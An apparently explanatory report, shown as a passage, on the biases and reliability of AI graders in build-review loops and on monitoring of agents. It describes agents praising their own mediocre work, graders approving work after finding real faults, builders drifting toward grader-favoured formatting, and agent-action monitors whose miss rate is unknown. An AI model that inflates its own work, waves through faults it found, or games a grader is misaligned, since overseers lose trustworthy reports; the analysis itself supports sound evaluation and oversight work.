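Showing both orders lowered accuracy on LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 7.5 points, GPT-4o by 11.1 and Llama by 6.5, and all three losses remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Much of the drop comes from the scoring method. LLMBar has no true ties, so a pair counts as an error whenever the two verdicts contradict each other, while a single verdict on the same pair would be right about half the time. If a quarter of the pairs get contradictory verdicts, accuracy falls by about 12 points even though the grader's judgment hasn't changed. On such tasks,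 a developer should treat a contradiction as a reason to check the pair again, for example with a program or a person, instead of as a final verdict.

### Warning the grader about a bias

Yin and colleagues tried two simpler corrections. They either warned the grader about a specific bias before it chose, or asked it to criticise its verdict for that bias and then decide again. The second method improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of grader and bias, by up to 15 points. It worked about as well when the prompt attributed the earlier verdict to another model.

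For invented citations, the warning worked better, correcting 62 of Claude's 106 errors, compared with 28 for the second look. When criticising its own verdict, Claude often identified the citation as fake but still judged the verdict unbiased, because the chosen answer was relevant to the question.

These gains may overstate the benefit. In the tests of citations, confident wording and formatting, the wrong answer always had the suspicious feature, so a grader could get a perfect score by always choosing the plainer answer. A warned grader might also reject correct answers that cite real sources, and the experiment wouldn't reveal it. Lukassen and colleagues put a general instruction to ignore length in every prompt, but current graders still reacted to padding.

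### Why an independent grader still has these biases

Position, length and style biases come from how the grader responds to an answer's presentation, so they don't require any connection with the builder. They can remain even if a developer uses a new session, hides the builder's reasoning, removes the author's name and chooses a grader from another company. The grader still reads one answer before the other, and each answer's headings and word count are unchanged.

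Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote Soumik's formatting pairs, but Claude and Llama also preferred the Markdown versions. A panel of graders wouldn't cancel a preference that most of its members share. Grading one artifact at a time avoids a choice between two positions, but the grader still sees the artifact's length and style.

A builder trained on such grades will gradually learn to write what the grader prefers, without any intention to deceive. Suppose a builder writes half of its answers in Markdown and half in plain prose, with no difference in quality. A grader compares random pairs and, when the formats differ, chooses Markdown 88% of the time. If p is the share of Markdown answers, their share among the winners is

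p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.88

With a starting share of 50%, this gives 69%. If the developer trains the builder to write like the winners and repeats the process, the share rises to 85% and then 95%. The grader would then prefer the new builder to the original 67% of the time, even though the answers are no better. The same thing happens without training if the developer tries many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one, because prompts that produce more formatting tend to win.

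Counting changed verdicts can miss part of this pressure, because a feature can raise the score without changing which answer wins. In the typed decision models, invented citations, swapped order, claims about what most people prefer, and emotional tone each moved the probability by more than 10 points on about a fifth of the prompts without changing the verdict. Many training methods use a score as the reward, and Lukassen and colleagues point out that such shifts matter when the probability is used this way.

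A builder can't normally choose where its answer appears in the prompt, but a revision loop can still introduce position bias. Suppose the loop always shows the current draft first and the revision second, and the grader chooses the second of two equally good texts 60% of the time. The loop will then accept 60% of revisions that are no better or worse than the draft. If the loop accepts a revision only when it wins in both orders, and the verdicts are independent as in the earlier example, the figure falls to 24%. For formatting, Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before grading, which removes the reward for Markdown but not any preference for length or tone.

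## Reports from systems in use

Some companies that run revision loops like these on real work publish accounts of how they went. These accounts can show that an arrangement is workable, what it costs and where it fails. They usually can't show what caused an improvement, because the company changed several things at once and had no comparison group. Help Net Security reports that Google's Elephant-Goldfish plugin has thousands of daily users, which shows that people can fit it into their work, but not that it finds more errors. When Farrag last searched the research literature, in November 2026, practitioners had written about the plugin, but no indexed study had compared it with a single fresh reviewer under controlled conditions.

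### Anthropic's planner, builder and grader

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of building whole applications with three Claude agents: a planner, a builder and a grader. The engineer had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where there is no test for whether a layout is good.

Moving the grading to a separate agent helped, but the new grader still graded work by a language model too generously. The main benefit was that the engineer could adjust the grader without changing the builder. Making a separate grader sceptical was much easier than making a builder critical of its own work.

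The first trials were on web page design. The engineer wrote criteria for coherence, originality, craft and usability, and gave the first two extra weight. The grader also received examples with detailed scores. It opened each page in a browser, took screenshots, scored the design and wrote a critique, which the builder used for the next version. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and could last four hours. Scores rose and then levelled off, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

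The builder had the criteria too, and even its first designs, made before any feedback, were noticeably better than those of a builder without the criteria. So part of the improvement came from the criteria themselves. Someone who saw only the first and last designs might have credited all of it to the grader.

For whole applications, the planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a specification, and the builder worked through it one feature at a time. Before the builder wrote any code, it agreed with the grader on what the feature should do and how to check it. For one stage of a game-making program, this agreement had 27 criteria. The agreement resembles the record of requirements that Farrag suggested, because the grader can compare the work with criteria decided beforehand. But the builder proposes the criteria it will be graded on, and they won't include a requirement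 that both agents overlook.

The grader then used Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the running program as a user would. It tested the interface, the server's responses and the contents of the database. If the score on any criterion fell below a fixed threshold, the builder had to try again.

Early versions of the grader still approved bad work after finding real faults in it, reasoning that the faults weren't a big deal. A fixed threshold can't prevent this, because the grader supplies the score. These versions also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The engineer read the logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote the prompt, repeating this several times before the grading was reasonable. The tuned grader still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. Since the standard was one person's judgement, we don't know how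 well the grader's verdicts would match anyone else's.

The engineer asked the three-agent system and a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's program looked fine at first, but the characters in its games didn't respond to any input. The three-agent version produced a playable game, although the engineer got stuck at a wall too high to jump over, and it cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison covers only one program from each, and the three-agent system also had a planner, a design guide and a far larger budget. A fairer test of the grader would have given the single agent the same specification and the same money.

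The engineer later tried to simplify the system by cutting many parts at once. The results got worse, and the engineer couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so the next attempt removed them one at a time. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, which could build an application without dividing the work into stages. The grader now ran only at the end of a build. On tasks the new model did reliably by itself, the grader had become an unnecessary expense.

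On harder tasks, the grader still found important gaps. One task was to build a browser-based music studio, which took about four hours and $124. The grader reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that the record button didn't capture any sound. It was less useful for judging the music because Claude can't hear.

This fits the earlier formula for how review changes accuracy, since a builder that makes fewer errors leaves fewer to repair, while the review takes as much work as before. Both Claude models in the account are now old, so a developer using a current one would have to test again which tasks still need a grader.

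### What coding tools let a reviewer read

Farrag read the documentation of eight tools for developing software with agents, including Google's plugin and GitHub's Spec Kit, to find out what each lets a reviewer see. Seven describe a review step. Four of those require a fresh context, one has the reviewer use the drafting discussion, and two don't specify whether the reviewer can see the conversation. Four direct the reviewer to the code, but only two explicitly list the original requirements as reading for the reviewer.

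Song's tool for cross-context review accepts only the artifact. The design reviewer in cc-sdd, another tool, can use the discussion, the requirements and the code. Google's plugin is in between. It can give most of its reviewers a reading list, but withholds it from the one that tests whether the document is understandable. All three tools offer a "review", but they would differ greatly in their chance of catching a timeout that contradicts an earlier agreement.

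Farrag's survey is based on what the documentation allows a reviewer to see, which may differ from what the reviewer sees in a particular run. It shows that fresh-context review has become a common design, but it doesn't measure how well the design works. A reviewer's instructions matter as well as what it reads. Help Net Security notes that the reviewers in Google's plugin are not explicitly told to look for security flaws, so a team that wants a security review has to set one up.

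### Google's advice on auditing graders

Google has also published advice on checking the graders. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the company's three-part method from October 2026.

A developer can check a grader's consistency by having it grade the same output several times and measuring how much the scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. Repeats within an hour may miss slower changes, however. Scale AI's *smoothing out llm variance* describes internal tests in which results from the same comparison of two agents changed by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next. A developer who compares today's scores with last week's could mistake such a change for progress, so it's safer to grade both versions on the same day. Scores can be stable and still reflect a position bias, so the developer still has to swap the order of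 the outputs being compared.

The second part is to compare the grader with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance. Suppose experts accept 90 of 100 answers and reject 10. A grader that passes 88 of the good answers and 6 of the bad ones agrees with the experts 92% of the time, but it passes most of the bad answers. Cohen's kappa reveals this problem because it removes chance agreement, in the same way as Goel and colleagues' similarity measure.

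The grader passes 94% of the answers and the experts pass 90%, so if their verdicts were unrelated they would agree 0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.10 = 85.2% of the time. They actually agree 92% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.852)/(1 − 0.852) ≈ 0.46, compared with zero for a grader that passed everything.

The third part is to use several graders. Google suggests giving each criterion to a separate grader, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for factual accuracy. It also recommends running at least two different models on the same output and checking for disagreement. Comparing models will catch some errors, but not those they share, as when Kohli's nine graders were unanimously wrong.

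Another Google page, Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, recommends rewriting the grader's prompt until its verdicts consistently match human ones, then testing it on new inputs. Anthropic's engineer rewrote the prompt this way but reported no test on new inputs. That test matters because a prompt rewritten to fix particular disagreements may work well only on those cases.

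### Graders compared with clinicians in Rwanda

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared model graders with experts who know the setting. They used 524 questions written by Rwandan community health workers, with answers from local clinicians and from language models. Six other clinicians worked in two groups of three. In each group, two scored every answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, and the third led a discussion whenever their scores were more than a point apart. Five model graders then scored the same answers using the same rubric and four examples of human scoring.

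In the study, a grader counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Grader | Criteria on which it was equivalent | Main direction of error | Effect of length (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 of 11 | Mixed | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 of 11 | Mixed | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 | Harsher on 8 criteria | 1.20 |
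| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 11 | More lenient on 8 criteria | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 | Mixed | 1.98 |
| Clinicians | | | 1.20 |

(The paper gives GPT-5's count as two in its results but one in its discussion.) The last column shows how the odds of a higher score change when an answer is one standard deviation longer. An even chance of a higher score becomes 72% with Claude's ratio of 2.57 and 55% with the clinicians' 1.20. The prompt told the graders not to let length influence them. Longer answers may have been more complete, but three graders rewarded length much more than the clinicians did.

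No grader was equivalent to the clinicians on demographic bias, meaning unfair assumptions about a patient's age, gender, ethnicity or income. The graders gave almost every answer a perfect score on this criterion, and the clinicians disagreed with those scores. Adding more graders wouldn't have helped, because they all made the same error.

Equivalence in average scores is a weak standard, because a grader could match the clinicians' average while scoring individual answers quite differently. Williams and colleagues measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. It averaged 0.22 between a model grader and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two model graders. A developer who treated agreement between models as a sign of accuracy would have been too confident.

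The best panel was equivalent on five criteria, one more than Claude alone, while a panel with equal weights was equivalent on only one. The best panel's weights were fitted to these same clinicians' scores, so it might do worse on new answers.

The clinicians' scores are a consensus among general practitioners with three to five years of experience, not known answers like test results, so a grader that disagreed might sometimes have been right. The clinicians also favoured answers written by other clinicians, with an odds ratio of 2.65, compared with 1.66 for Gemini, the grader that most favoured its own family. The clinicians' answers may have suited local practice better or sounded more familiar. The graders had no Rwandan treatment guidelines in their prompt, and adding them might have narrowed the gap.

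Developers will be tempted to use the graders anyway because they are cheaper. A clinician's evaluation cost $9.17 per answer, while Claude, the most expensive of the model graders, cost about 12 cents.

Other medical studies have found much closer agreement. *HealthBench*, OpenAI's 2025 medical benchmark, reports that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria it assessed. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians, and a kappa of 0.852, for a grader that sorted AI answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories. One likely reason is that *HealthBench* graders check whether an answer meets a specific requirement, such as naming the right dose, while graders using the Rwandan rubric score broad qualities, such as "understanding of local context", from 1 to 5. The studies also used different models, patients and languages,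 so the rubric may not explain the whole gap.

### Anthropic's models as raters of Anthropic's research

Developers also use their own models to rate work in which they have a direct interest. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Its own models produced the ratings behind this estimate. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the estimate drew on internal records, including Slack messages.

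The scale, developed by the research group Epoch AI, runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI "collaborates", which means it can do large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Because so much of the work is at level 3, a small upward bias in the rater could considerably raise the reported share at level 4. Suppose exactly 90% of the work is at level 3 or 4, and the rater rates one in ten level 3 tasks as level 4 but makes no other errors. An observed level 4 share of 26% would then correspond to a true share of about 19%.

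The growth since February is harder to attribute to errors by the rater. If it had wrongly rated even 2% of all other work as led by Claude, the February figure couldn't have been below 1%. This assumes the rater's error rate was the same in both months. The rate might have been higher in August, because more of the work was close to the line between collaborating and leading.

Anthropic was still planning outside checks when the figure came out. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that the company intended to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them about the same access to internal systems and data as employees. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Embedded evaluators could draw a random sample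 of tasks, ask the people involved to rate them without seeing the model's rating, and apply the correction formulas from the theory section.

Anthropic published figures on its automated monitoring of agents. One monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reads records of completed work and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. The figures show that a company can monitor about 30,000 agents at once, but not how many violations the monitors miss. A low block rate could mean that agents rarely attempt violations or that the monitor lets too many through. To find out, people would have to read a sample of the records that no system flagged, or plant violations and count how many the monitors catch.

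### What tests and proof checkers leave to judgement

A program can grade some work instead of a model. In the game-making example, a script could press an arrow key and check whether the character had moved. The single agent's game would have failed that test every time, and the script couldn't have generated reasons to approve it anyway. Developers can turn many of a reviewer's findings into such tests, so they don't have to rely on the reviewer to notice the same fault in later versions.

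A formal proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs someone chose. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. Confident wording, attractive formatting and the author's identity don't affect the result. An invalid proof fails even if the builder and grader have all the same gaps in their knowledge.

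But the kernel checks only the theorem as written. Suppose a developer wants a proof that a sorting function works, and specifies only that its output must be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and the kernel will accept a proof that it does. The specification also needs to say that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. Lean's conventions can also make a formal statement look like the intended theorem but mean something else. For example, Lean's standard library defines division by zero as zero, and subtracting 5 from 3 gives zero when both are natural numbers.

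Someone also has to check that the proof doesn't rely on an unwanted axiom or on Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. This is quick because Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem. The reader can then skip the proof, which may be thousands of lines long, and concentrate on the statement and its definitions. A model can help compare these with the request, but if it misread the request when writing them, it may misread it again when checking.

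Many questions about an application are never formally specified. A program could search every level of the retro game for a route to the end and report the wall that nobody can jump over. But someone first has to decide that players should be able to finish every level, and the developer can't use a search to find out whether the game is fun.
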